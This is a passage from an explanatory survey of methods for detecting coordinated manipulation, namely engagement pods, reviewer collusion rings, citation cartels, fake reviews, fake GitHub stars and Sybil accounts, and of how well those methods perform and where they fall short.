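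Weerasinghe and colleagues also examined whether pods make an account more popular outside the pod. From a sample of 800 users, they excluded 283 with too few posts and compared the comments on the rest's non-pod posts before and after they first used a pod. Comments per post at least doubled for 70% of these users, and the average increase within that 70% was fivefold. Users who put a larger share of their posts into pods also saw larger increases, after adjustment for pod size, calendar date and several other factors. But the researchers did not assign users to pods at random, and people may join pods when they start working harder on their accounts, which would lead to growth anyway. They also relied on the classifier to identify later non-pod posts, so some of the extra comments could have come from pods it missed.

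On X, some accounts openly promise to follow anyone who follows them. In *#TeamFollowBack*, Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024) attracted such accounts with decoys and found 12 communities from 12 countries, some with a clear political agenda. The accounts were newer and more engaged than others, and had more followers. Classifiers that used an account's profile and immediate network had some success, but Elmas and colleagues found high recall difficult to achieve, even though these accounts advertise what they do. Many ordinary users also return follows, so that habit alone does not distinguish them from these accounts.

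### Reviewers who bid on each other's papers

Reciprocal endorsement brings a larger reward in peer review, where one favourable report can help get a paper accepted. In August 2026, AAAI, which runs one of the largest AI conferences, wrote to its community about evidence that people were coordinating outside the system to review each other's papers (AAAI, 2026).

Most reviewers at such conferences are also authors. Reviewers first bid on papers by marking the ones they would like to review. A program then looks for the assignment with the highest total match score, subject to limits on each reviewer's workload. The task is too large to do by hand. For its 2026 conference, for example, AAAI had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers.

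A positive bid can greatly raise a reviewer's match score for a paper. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula based on the one a large machine-learning conference used in 2016. The formula rates the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's earlier work from 0 to 1, then doubles the score if the reviewer bids positively. A reviewer with a similarity of 0.5 who bids positively therefore ranks above one with a similarity of 0.9 who does not.

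If two authors bid on each other's papers and the program assigns them those papers, they form a review cycle of length two. *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible* defines longer cycles similarly, with each reviewer reviewing a paper by the next person in the sequence and the last reviewing a paper by the first.

AAAI's 2021 conference excluded cycles of two, in which two people review each other's papers. In the main assignment runs for the 2027 conference, the program may not create such a cycle between people who bid on each other's papers. It penalises cycles without mutual bids but does not forbid them, because they can occur naturally in narrow fields. Organisers will check the reviews in any remaining cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. People who arranged reciprocal reviews risk having their papers rejected and being banned for several years.

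### Honest mutual bids

Whether mutual bids are a useful sign of collusion depends on how often honest reviewers bid on each other's papers. Jecmen and colleagues examined bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, 398 of whom they treated as authors. They assumed that all the bids were honest, because reviewers could opt out of the dataset and colluders had a strong reason to do so. They counted the groups in which every member had bid on at least one paper by every other member.

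| Size of group | Groups in which everyone bid on everyone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,113 |
| 3 | 885 |
| 4 | 455 |
| 5 | 121 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 7 or more | 0 |

A mutual bid is therefore very weak evidence of a deal, and so is a complete set of mutual bids among five people. The exact counts are uncertain because the dataset did not name the papers' authors. Jecmen and colleagues instead picked three people at random from those with a conflict of interest on each paper and treated them as its authors.

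No honest group of seven or more people had all bid on each other's papers, so a larger ring that did ought to stand out. To test this, Jecmen and colleagues added artificial rings to the data and ran several algorithms that search for unusually dense groups. One of them, TellTail, used only mutual bids and had previously found fraudulent followers on Twitter. When all the members of a ring bid on each other's papers, TellTail's output overlapped with the true ring by an average of 3% for a ring of 12 and 85% for a ring of 14. The algorithm isn't given the ring's size, so it has to rank the ring as more unusual than every other group of any size. This seems to be why it fails on rings of about a dozen or fewer.

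Across all the methods and both datasets, the overlap for a ring of 10 never exceeded 31%. Colluders who escaped detection still got to review up to 30% of the other members' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Shared expertise is a major reason honest reciprocal endorsement can be mistaken for manipulation. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a small conference in which language models played 140 reviewers. The researchers grouped some reviewers into rings of two or three whose papers matched each other's expertise, then ran the same conference with the ring members acting honestly and with them colluding. When honest, ring members reviewed 18% to 23% of the targeted papers because they were suitable reviewers. When colluding, they reviewed 62% to 64% and scored those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than their honest co-reviewers did.

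In the simulation with 18 colluders, one search for dense groups caught 16 of them but flagged 89 reviewers in total. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the strongest possible bids, TellTail flagged about four reviewers, three of whom were colluders. The strongest bids were informative because honest reviewers gave them to only 16% to 18% of the targeted papers. Colluders could remove most of this evidence by bidding a little less eagerly, though they would lose some of their advantage.

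### Strangers who trade reviews

Colluders no longer need to know each other beforehand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts on social platforms in which reviewers seek partners for a particular conference. Reviewers usually propose that each bid on the other's paper and give it a high score if assigned to review it.

Xing and Brian argue that strangers keep such a bargain because the exchange is repeated. If they never met again, a reviewer would gain nothing by praising the partner's paper, since the score of their own paper depends on what the partner does, and each would do better to avoid the effort and the risk. But authors see the reviews of their own papers, another deadline comes within a few months, and the recruitment group remembers who failed to deliver.

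They express this as a condition on δ, the weight that a colluder gives to the next round compared with the present one. It includes the chance that the partnership will last that long. Cooperation can survive only if

δ ≥ (*dP* + *c*)/*b* + *k*/(ρ*b*)

where *b* is the value of receiving an inflated review, *d* the chance that organisers detect one, *P* the penalty, *c* the effort of writing one, *k* the cost of using up a bid and ρ the chance that a bid wins the paper. Suppose the penalty is worth 5*b*, the effort 0.08*b* and the bid 0.02*b*, and 31% of bids succeed. With a 5% chance of detection, δ has to be at least 0.39. With a 15% chance it has to be at least 0.89, which is more than the 0.85 that Xing and Brian assume, so the partnership collapses.

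The effort is assumed to be 0.08*b* for a review written with the help of a language model and 0.40*b* for one written by hand. The higher figure would raise the requirement from 0.39 to 0.71 at a 5% chance of detection. None of these values comes from real colluders, so the formula is more useful for showing which changes would make a partnership fragile than for predicting how many partnerships exist.

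### How detectors perform on pairs and rings

No conference publishes its bids and assignments in full, so Xing and Brian built a simulation with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 25%. They made 5% of the reviewers collude and matched them with partners in closely related subjects. They then tried four kinds of detector, based on odd individual bids, dense groups, pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers, and papers that did not suit their reviewers.

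They set each detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 5% and measured its F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *q* as 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). An F1 of 1 means the detector flags every colluder and nobody else.

| How colluders bid | Precision of cycle detection | Recall of cycle detection | F1 of cycle detection | Best F1 of any detector | Bids that won the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
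| Pairs, undisguised | 36% | 10% | 0.156 | 0.156 | 31% |
| Pairs with extra bids as cover | 53% | 23% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 27% |
| Rings, each member bidding on the next one's paper | 9% | 2% | 0.032 | 0.110 | 26% |
| Rings with cover bids and manipulated match scores | 25% | 8% | 0.115 | 0.216 | 67% |

Adding a third person almost eliminated the signal, because in a ring of three no two people bid on each other's papers. Colluding pairs who bid on many other papers to look normal were easier to find, because those bids formed more accidental cycles with honest authors.

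The ceiling of 0.322 depends on the choice of threshold. In the simulation, 6.8% of honest reviewers were in a cycle of two by accident. A detector limited to flagging 5% of honest reviewers therefore cannot flag everyone in a cycle and can flag only those in several cycles. When Xing and Brian allowed a false positive rate of 10%, the F1 for undisguised pairs rose to 0.567. That rate would put roughly 580 honest reviewers under suspicion, and the F1 for rings was still 0.145.

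Searching for longer cycles had limited benefit. Including cycles of three raised the F1 for rings of three from 0.032 to 0.248, but it also raised the share of honest reviewers in at least one cycle to 12%. Including cycles of four raised that share to 18%, and the F1 for rings of four was only 0.141.

Disguise limits the number of favours a ring can deliver. A member who bids only on the next person's paper delivers one favour, while a member who bids on everyone else's papers can deliver several. Disguised favours can still do serious damage. With a 5% share of colluders and about 1,500 acceptances, pairs with cover bids pushed 51 honest papers out of the accepted set, and simple rings pushed out 13. Rings that also manipulated the match scores pushed out 70.

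For colluders working in pairs, a paper's chance of acceptance rose from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in groups of four, because larger groups competed among themselves for the same three review slots. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the displaced papers and their replacements were both close to the acceptance threshold and of nearly equal quality. An organiser who checked only the overall standard of the conference would therefore notice nothing. The researchers whose 70 papers were rejected bore almost all of the harm.

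### Changing who reviews what

Conferences can also make collusion less effective without identifying the colluders. Cycle-free assignment forbids review cycles up to a chosen length. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a ban on cycles of two did not reduce the quality of honest matches, but it cut the success of undisguised colluding pairs only from 31% to 26%. The ban doesn't apply when only one partner receives the other's paper, and the other can return the favour at the next conference. It also doesn't cover longer rings.

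Randomised assignment limits the probability that any given reviewer gets a particular paper. With a limit of about 35%, the success rate of the most effective rings fell from 67% to 31%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality.

Randomness also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. A reviewer whose paper never reaches their partner cannot tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. When 67% of bids succeed, an honest partner fails three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so dropping a partner after three failures is reasonable. When 31% succeed, this happens 33% of the time. Colluders then have to be so patient that a cheat can exploit them for several rounds. Xing and Brian conclude that organisers should publish the limit, because colluders who don't know about it may go on trusting each other. This mechanism works on strangers, but colleagues in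 the same department can get around it by showing each other their bids on screen.

### Removing a group's reviews

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is run after the scores are in, unlike detectors that examine bids, which do not use the reviews. The test removes all the reviews by a suspected group and recalculates which papers would have been accepted. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which measures a bidder's influence by comparing the outcome with and without that bidder.

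If a group's own papers do much worse without its reviews, its members may have promoted one another. The method also measures how much the group lowered the scores of competing papers and how strongly reviewers disagreed about the group's papers. It compares these results with those of 200 random groups of the same size, and flags a group only if fewer than about 1% of the random groups have results as extreme.

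Conference organisers don't know which groups to test, so the method first sorts reviewers by research interests and institutions. It picks the most suspicious clusters, then adds or removes one person at a time for as long as this makes a cluster look more suspicious. Each of the three measures produces its own list of suspects. Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the method on data from a 2021 machine-learning conference, into which they had inserted rings of 2 to 150 people.

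Combining the three lists caught about 80% of the colluders with a precision of about 55%. Requiring at least two lists to agree raised precision above 90% for larger rings but caught only about 20% of their members. The combined list's F1 of about 0.65 is higher than the best results in Xing and Brian's simulation (0.322 at a false positive rate of 5% and 0.567 at 10%), but the inserted colluders were much easier to detect because they gave their own group's papers top scores and marked everyone else's down severely. The combined list also contained about 150 people even when the ring was small, so with a ring of 10 at least 93% of the people on it would have been innocent. It became statistically significant in every trial only for rings of about 30 or more, which are far larger than the pairs in the recruitment posts.

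The false positive rate of under 1% also may not hold for honest specialists. Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned reviews at random because the real data did not show who had reviewed what, so their honest groups had no shared tastes. But ten people who work on the same unfashionable method may review each other's papers and sincerely like them more than outsiders do. Removing their reviews would lower their papers' scores, just as it would for a ring, so they would look suspicious when compared with random groups.

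### Small research fields and the case of *Zootaxa*

Citations raise the same problem over a much longer period. A paper can generally cite only earlier work, so two papers almost never cite each other, as Garlaschelli and Loffredo note. Reciprocity appears when analysts add up the citations of each author or journal. Prost's citation cartels would then show up as mutual links, but so would any small field whose members read each other's work.

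Suppose 20 specialists each cite 10 of the other 19. They make 200 of 380 possible links, a density of 0.53, so chance alone would make about 53% of the links mutual. If that is the share observed, the corrected reciprocity within the field is zero. But if an analyst took the density from a discipline of 2,000 people who each cite 10 others, *a* would be 0.005 and the same 20 people would score 0.52 for the same behaviour. The analyst would then mistake the effect of the field's small size for favouritism.

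A well-known dispute over honest citation within a narrow field began in 2020, when the data company Clarivate suppressed the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, a large journal for the classification of animals. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to its recent articles. Clarivate acted because an unusually large share of *Zootaxa*'s citations came from the journal itself. Taxonomists protested that anyone who describes a new species has to cite earlier descriptions of its relatives, many of which had appeared in *Zootaxa*. Clarivate reinstated the journal within weeks.

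The case is good evidence that a high self-citation rate can have an innocent cause. If one journal published 40% of the papers in an isolated field, and authors cited relevant work regardless of where it appeared, about 40% of the citations to the journal would come from its own papers. A fixed limit on self-citation would penalise the journal for its share of the field. The limit would have to rise with that share, although a dominant journal could then add some unwarranted self-citations without exceeding it.

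The *Zootaxa* case is much weaker evidence about mutual citation, because a journal that cites itself has no partner. Garlaschelli and Loffredo exclude links from a member to itself before they calculate reciprocity, so *Zootaxa* could have doubled its self-citations without changing *r*. Clarivate assesses exchanges between journals separately, as citation stacking, and the reinstatement of *Zootaxa* did not establish how many mutual citations between two journals are too many.

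The journal's total also doesn't show how often individual authors cited each other, because a citation from one *Zootaxa* article to another counts as self-citation for the journal even if the two authors have never met. Some presumably did cite each other, as specialists do, but measuring how often would require a count by author. Even that count could not show whether a particular citation was deserved. A conference organiser can compare a suspicious review with two other reviews of the same paper, but in a field of 20 people almost everyone qualified to judge a citation is already part of the network.

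## Clusters of accounts that act alike

Fifty hired reviewers can promote a product without endorsing one another, and they can avoid a burst by spreading their reviews over months. But if they also review other products for the same broker, their review histories will overlap far more than those of unrelated customers. A co-action network shows these overlaps.

### From shared items to a network

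The standard procedure starts with a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a product, a hashtag or a reposted message. Each cell holds the number of times the account used the item. Having a rare item in common is more informative than having a popular one in common, so analysts give rare items more weight. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) multiply each count by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, an item that 800 of them used gets a weight of 0.81, and an item that only ten used gets 4.62.

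Analysts then measure the similarity of two accounts as the cosine of the angle between their rows. They multiply the two accounts' weighted counts for each item, add up the results and divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

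Suppose two accounts each used the popular item once, and each also used a rare item that the other did not. Their similarity is 0.81<sup>2</sup>/(0.81<sup>2</sup> + 4.62<sup>2</sup>), or 0.03. If they had shared the rare item and used different popular ones, the similarity would be 0.97. Without the weights, both values would be 0.5.

Analysts link every pair of accounts that has some similarity, then remove links weaker than a threshold. A community-detection algorithm searches the remaining links for groups whose members have many more links to one another than to outsiders.

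The procedure needs a rule for when two items count as the same, which is difficult for video. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (2025), Wohlert, Vega and colleagues studied 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. When someone downloads a video and uploads it again, the sound stays the same but TikTok's identifier for the music changes, so a search for identical identifiers would miss the copy. Searching for shared audio instead links otherwise unrelated videos that use the same trending sound. Wohlert and colleagues therefore also compared near-duplicates in speech, images and descriptions. Each kind of comparison revealed different groups, and they found some accounts with similarly built usernames that were active only around the election.

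An analyst with several kinds of co-action also has to decide how to combine them. Requiring accounts to match on every kind finds only the most tightly coordinated accounts, while accepting a match on any one kind includes many more. A common compromise is to add all the links into one network, but *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* reports that this can hide groups that are visible when each kind is kept separate.

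### Busy accounts overlap by chance

A threshold on raw similarity treats all accounts alike, although active accounts overlap much more by chance. Silva and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of accounts from a dataset on a Cuban information operation. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity near 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would have linked the accounts in each pair. Among random pairs with the same activity, fewer than 1% would have overlapped as much as the less active pair, but more than 90% would have overlapped as much as the more active pair.

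The null model used for comparison shuffles a list in which each line records one use of an item by an account. Shuffling only the item column leaves every account as active and every item as popular as before, but breaks any connection between particular accounts and particular items. Any similarity between accounts in the shuffled data therefore comes only from their activity and the items' popularity. The median similarity between equally active accounts in the shuffled data is about 0.2 for accounts with ten uses and above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

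Shuffling a large dataset many times takes too long, so Silva and colleagues approximate it. For each combination of activity levels, they draw items at random from the list 100,000 times and calculate the similarity each time. If β of these draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the pair's *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000)

If 499 of the draws show at least as much overlap as the pair, the pair's *p* is 0.005. A low *p* means that chance rarely produces so much overlap.

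One low *p* value is still weak evidence, because a network contains so many pairs. Silva and colleagues found a *p* below 0.01 in fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 linked pairs. Chance alone should produce values that low in about 1% of pairs, so the less active Cuban pair could easily be a coincidence. A case against an account needs evidence from several kinds of behaviour or several partners.

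### Combining the evidence and testing it

Silva and colleagues calculated separate *p*-values for reposts, hashtags and web links, then combined them for each pair of accounts using either the smallest value or the product. If a pair has a *p* of 0.1 on all three, the smallest is 0.1 and the product is 0.001. The product reflects moderate evidence from several sources, but it is no longer a probability. Even if the three values were independent, chance would produce a product of 0.001 or less about 3% of the time.

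To give each account a single score based on all its pairs, the researchers tried the smallest value among its partners, the product over all partners, the number of partners with a combined value below 0.05, and a centrality measure that scores accounts higher when their partners are themselves well connected. With two ways of combining the behaviours, this gave eight variants. The product shrinks with every partner added, so it partly reflects how many other accounts share anything with the account.

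Each variant was tested on nine information operations that platforms had identified, and scored by AUC, which measures how well it ranked campaign accounts above ordinary ones. Multiplying at both stages gave the highest average AUC, about 0.75.

| Operation | Campaign accounts in the dataset | Campaign accounts scored | AUC when multiplying at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 1.00 |
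| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,658 | 2,822 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 0.34 |

Results varied widely around the average. For Iran 6, six of the eight variants had an AUC below 0.5, so they generally ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts. The choice of ordinary accounts may explain this. These accounts belong to people who posted about related topics on similar dates, and the null model does not account for shared topics. People who follow one cause, including activists, will share more hashtags and links than shuffled data would predict.

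The scores also cover only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and at least ten different items that others also used. Only about half of the campaign accounts and 4% of the ordinary ones met these conditions. For Ecuador, the AUC of 0.93 therefore covers only 227 of the 786 campaign accounts, and the method can't rank the rest. A campaign can also weaken the evidence against itself by making an item popular, because sharing a popular item is more likely under the null model. Silva and colleagues also ignored timing, so two accounts that shared the same links a year apart counted as similar.

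### Lockstep likes

Timing can make a much smaller overlap suspicious. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to find groups of accounts that "liked" the same Pages at around the same time, which the paper calls lockstep behaviour. A group of at least *n* accounts is in lockstep if they all like the same *m* or more Pages, and their likes for each Page fall within a window of fixed length. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so accounts can't avoid detection just by waiting between jobs.

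Facebook kept its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 accounts, five Pages and a one-week window. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages quickly. All 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, because a group counts only if its accounts like at least five of the same Pages. Only 19 accounts can like each of the other 96 Pages within a week. The total is 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19, or 5,824 likes out of a possible 100,000. After that, the attacker can add fewer than three likes per Page per day.

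This calculation assumes that the attacker fills one Page after another. If each account instead liked 30 of the 100 Pages at random, the attacker would place 30,000 likes, and almost certainly no 20 accounts would have five Pages in common. Facebook's version is harder to evade than this suggests, because it also counts accounts that match on most of a group's Pages. Beutel and colleagues note that finding the attacker's best plan is a version of an old mathematical problem that was unsolved when they wrote.

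Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from a randomly chosen like. It finds the accounts that liked the same Page around the same time, looks for other Pages that many of them also liked together, and then searches again for accounts that fit the enlarged set of Pages. It repeats this until the group stops changing. Because each run starts from different likes, later runs can find groups that earlier ones missed. In a test on 3.3 billion likes, with 1,000 starting points per run, an average of only 13% of the accounts caught were new after the eleventh run.

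In simulated data, a single run found nearly all the accounts in large attacks and flagged no honest ones, but it often missed attacks that barely met the definition. On Facebook, staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups and concluded that all of them had obtained their likes by deceit. With a sample that small, the true share of deceitful groups could be as low as about 87%.

Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13 cases, and other malware, stolen passwords and trickery accounted for the remaining four. Most groups therefore involved real people whose accounts someone else had used. Facebook removed part of the past month's likes from the accounts it caught and barred them from liking Pages for the next month. Removing the likes corrects the like counts, but the ban also affects people whose only mistake was installing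 a malicious extension.

### Dense groups and camouflage

An attacker can also make planted accounts look less alike by adding *camouflage*, which is ordinary-looking activity that helps them pass as honest raters. Suppose 50 accounts each rate the same 20 products. If all products count equally, any two of these accounts have a cosine similarity of 1. If each account then rates 200 other products that none of the other 49 accounts rate, the similarity falls to 20/220, or 0.09. The planted votes have not changed, but the similarity drops because cosine similarity divides by each account's total activity.

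*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) avoids that division. It scores a set of accounts and products by adding up the ratings that connect them and dividing by the number of accounts and products in the set. The 50 accounts and 20 products have 1,000 ratings between them, so in the simplest version they score 1,000/70, or 14.3. The extra ratings go to products outside the set, so the score stays at 14.3 however many the attacker adds.

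The full version gives less weight to ratings of products that many people have rated, since popular products normally attract many ratings. A rating's weight is 1/log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of ratings the product has. An account can't lower the weight of its planted ratings by rating other products, because those ratings don't change *d* for the planted product. Hooi and colleagues prove that camouflage can't reduce a planted group's score under any weighting of this kind. The proof would fail if the weights depended on the accounts' own activity, because attackers could then reduce the weight of their planted ratings by adding unrelated ones, just as they can reduce cosine similarity.

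To find a high-scoring set, the algorithm starts with every account and product. It repeatedly removes whichever one contributes the least weight to the remaining set, and records the score after each removal. It then returns the set that scored highest. This may not be the best possible set, but Hooi and colleagues prove that it scores at least half as much as the best possible set.

That proof limits how dense a hidden group can be. If the densest honest group in the data scores 5 in the simple version and a planted group scores more than 10, the algorithm must return a set that scores more than 5, which no purely honest set can do. With 50 accounts and 20 products, a planted group scores above 10 once it has more than 700 of the 1,000 possible ratings. To avoid this guarantee, an attacker has to stay at or below 700 ratings, whatever camouflage the accounts use.

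The guarantee ensures only that the returned set contains planted ratings, and the set may also include honest accounts. Its strength depends on how dense honest groups are. On a site where fans rate everything by the same author, the densest honest group might score 15, and the planted group could then have all 1,000 ratings without exceeding the limit. In data from the travel site TripAdvisor, the guarantee would have applied once a group of 50 accounts targeting 100 hotels or restaurants had posted about 100 of the 5,000 possible reviews. The TripAdvisor figure assumes that planted reviews make up at least half of each target's total, so it doesn't cover a few planted reviews for a business that already has many honest ones.

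Hooi and colleagues planted 200 accounts and 200 products in a small set of Amazon reviews, with and without camouflage. Once the accounts had reviewed at least 4% of the possible targets, the F1 score for detecting them was above 0.95 in every case, including when the attacker had taken over real users' accounts. The planted group stood out clearly because honest reviews covered only 0.06% of the possible account-product pairs.

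The harder test used a 2009 record of who followed whom on Twitter, with 41.7 million users. The algorithm returned a set of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups present. The researchers then judged a random sample from each group, mixed with other accounts so that they didn't know which was which. They classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of randomly chosen ones. The set clearly contained much more fraud than usual, and many of its members had advertised services that sold followers. But the labels were incomplete, so the true share of fraudulent accounts in the set could be well above or below these figures.

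### Amazon products that bought reviews

Researchers can get better labels by watching the people who recruit reviewers. For *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds for five-star reviews, and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting there. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing products that appeared near these products in Amazon's search results.

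They then reversed the usual network by linking products that shared reviewers. People who sell reviews are far fewer than the millions of customers who might review a normal product, so products that bought reviews shared many reviewers and formed tight clusters. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | AUC | Review buyers flagged (recall) | Comparison products flagged |
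|---|---|---|---|
| Links between products | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network was the best single source of information, although ordinary metadata came close. The network's advantage may be greater in the long run, since sellers can ask for differently worded reviews or change their timing more easily than they can find new reviewers. Part of that advantage could come from how the researchers collected the data. They found all the review buyers in the same Facebook groups, where the products were bound to share reviewers, but chose the comparison products from search results.

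The false positive rate of 11.9% may be an overestimate or an underestimate. Some of the comparison products may have bought reviews elsewhere, in which case the classifier was right to flag them. But review buyers made up more than a third of the data, and precision would be lower if they were rarer. If they made up 5% of 10,000 products, the same classifier would flag about 416 buyers and 1,130 other products, for a precision of 27%. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues warn that banning flagged sellers would be costly for innocent sellers and could tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors.

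The researchers also tested whether a platform could find the clusters without labels. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their metadata and network position. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This is encouraging but partly circular, because their earlier classifier, which used the same kinds of information, had identified the suspects.

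In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) checked a later method against recruitment they had observed independently. Using only public data, they recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products from the recruitment groups, and some of the other 13 may have recruited reviewers outside the observed groups. Precision is usually highest at the top of such a list, so this 87% figure can't be applied to everything the method flags. In Amazon data from 2023, nearly one in five five-star reviews sat within structures that the method associates with recruitment, but an unknown share of these suspicious reviews could be sincere.

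### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

Programmers publish software projects, called repositories, on GitHub, and users can give them stars. Many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality, and merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents StarScout, a tool built to find such stars in public records from July 2019 to December 2024.

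StarScout flags accounts that star a single repository and do almost nothing else, as well as groups of accounts that act in lockstep. It detects lockstep behaviour with the CopyCatch algorithm, which searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in total, about five million of them from lockstep groups.

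A repository with some fake stars has not necessarily bought any. Many popular repositories had a few, probably because the fake accounts had starred them as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 of them and they made up most of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

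StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the 15,672 accounts (76%) in a known malware campaign that had used starred repositories to attract victims. One campaign is a narrow basis for estimating recall, and these accounts may have been unusually easy to catch.

Precision was harder to measure because nobody could confirm which stars were fake. The researchers instead checked what had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

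| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison sample | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Everything with suspected fake stars | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| After the monthly filter | 90.4% | 57.1% |

The filter made a large difference, especially for accounts, so the raw signs had probably flagged many innocent users. A person who signs up, stars a friend's project and never returns looks like a throwaway account. Even after the filter, the deletions are only a rough guide to precision. GitHub may have removed some repositories for copyright violations, since many had names that suggested pirated software. An account that still exists may be honest, or GitHub may not have caught it.

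He, Kapravelos and colleagues say that their evidence alone does not justify removing a repository or account, and that removal would usually require private information such as internet addresses. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, it would have wrongly flagged about 180. The filter also counts stars that someone else could have bought for a repository, so a rival could get an honest project flagged.

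### Networks of trust

Another way to find fake (Sybil) accounts is to look at their friendships instead of their votes. Fake accounts can befriend one another freely, but they can befriend an honest user only if that user accepts. If few honest users accept, only a few links connect the fake accounts to everyone else.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues use this bottleneck in SybilRank, a method described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. It first divides a fixed amount of trust among accounts the platform knows to be honest. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. The rounds stop early, and their number grows with the logarithm of the network's size. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the least trusted at the bottom.

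Stopping early matters because trust would eventually spread evenly across all the links, including those between fake accounts. Suppose 10,000 honest accounts and 1,000 fake ones have 20 friends each, and only 100 links connect the two groups. If trust spreads evenly within each group, about 0.05% of the honest group's trust crosses over in each round. After 13 rounds, the fake accounts hold 0.6% of all the trust, and an honest account has about 16 times as much as a fake one. But if half of each fake account's friends are honest, 10,000 links connect the two groups. Trust then evens out within a few rounds, and the ranking can't separate them.

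The method worked well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users at the time. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were close to 100% of the lowest 50,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user complaints were fake. The figures for the lowest-ranked accounts don't show how many fake accounts ranked higher. Cao and colleagues intended the ranking to guide human inspectors, because they thought automatic suspension would affect too many real users.

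Critics have challenged both the logic of these methods and their assumption about friendships. In 2010 Viswanath and colleagues showed that several earlier methods, despite their different algorithms, all work by detecting communities. They separate accounts well connected to the trusted starting points from the rest. Honest users who know mainly one another, such as students at a remote college, can therefore look like fake accounts. SybilRank reduces this problem by choosing trusted accounts from many communities, but the platform has to identify those communities and find honest members in each.

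*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) challenged the assumption that fake accounts link mostly to each other. It examined about 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, then China's largest social network, and found that 80% had no link to another known fake. Most of the rest belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts. That group had about 135,000 links between its members and 9.8 million links to other users, or roughly 155 outside links per account. Every connected group of fakes had more outside links than internal ones.

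Even the links between fake accounts seem to have been mostly accidental. The operators used software that sent friend requests to popular users. Successful fakes became popular, so the software sometimes sent them requests from other fakes, and fakes accept almost everyone. These friendships formed at random points in the accounts' lives, whereas they should have come first if operators had created them deliberately to make the accounts look established.

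The sample may be biased, because a detector built by Yang and colleagues found about 100,000 of the accounts partly by looking for users whose friends did not know one another. Excluding those accounts, at least three quarters of the fakes would still have had no link to another fake.

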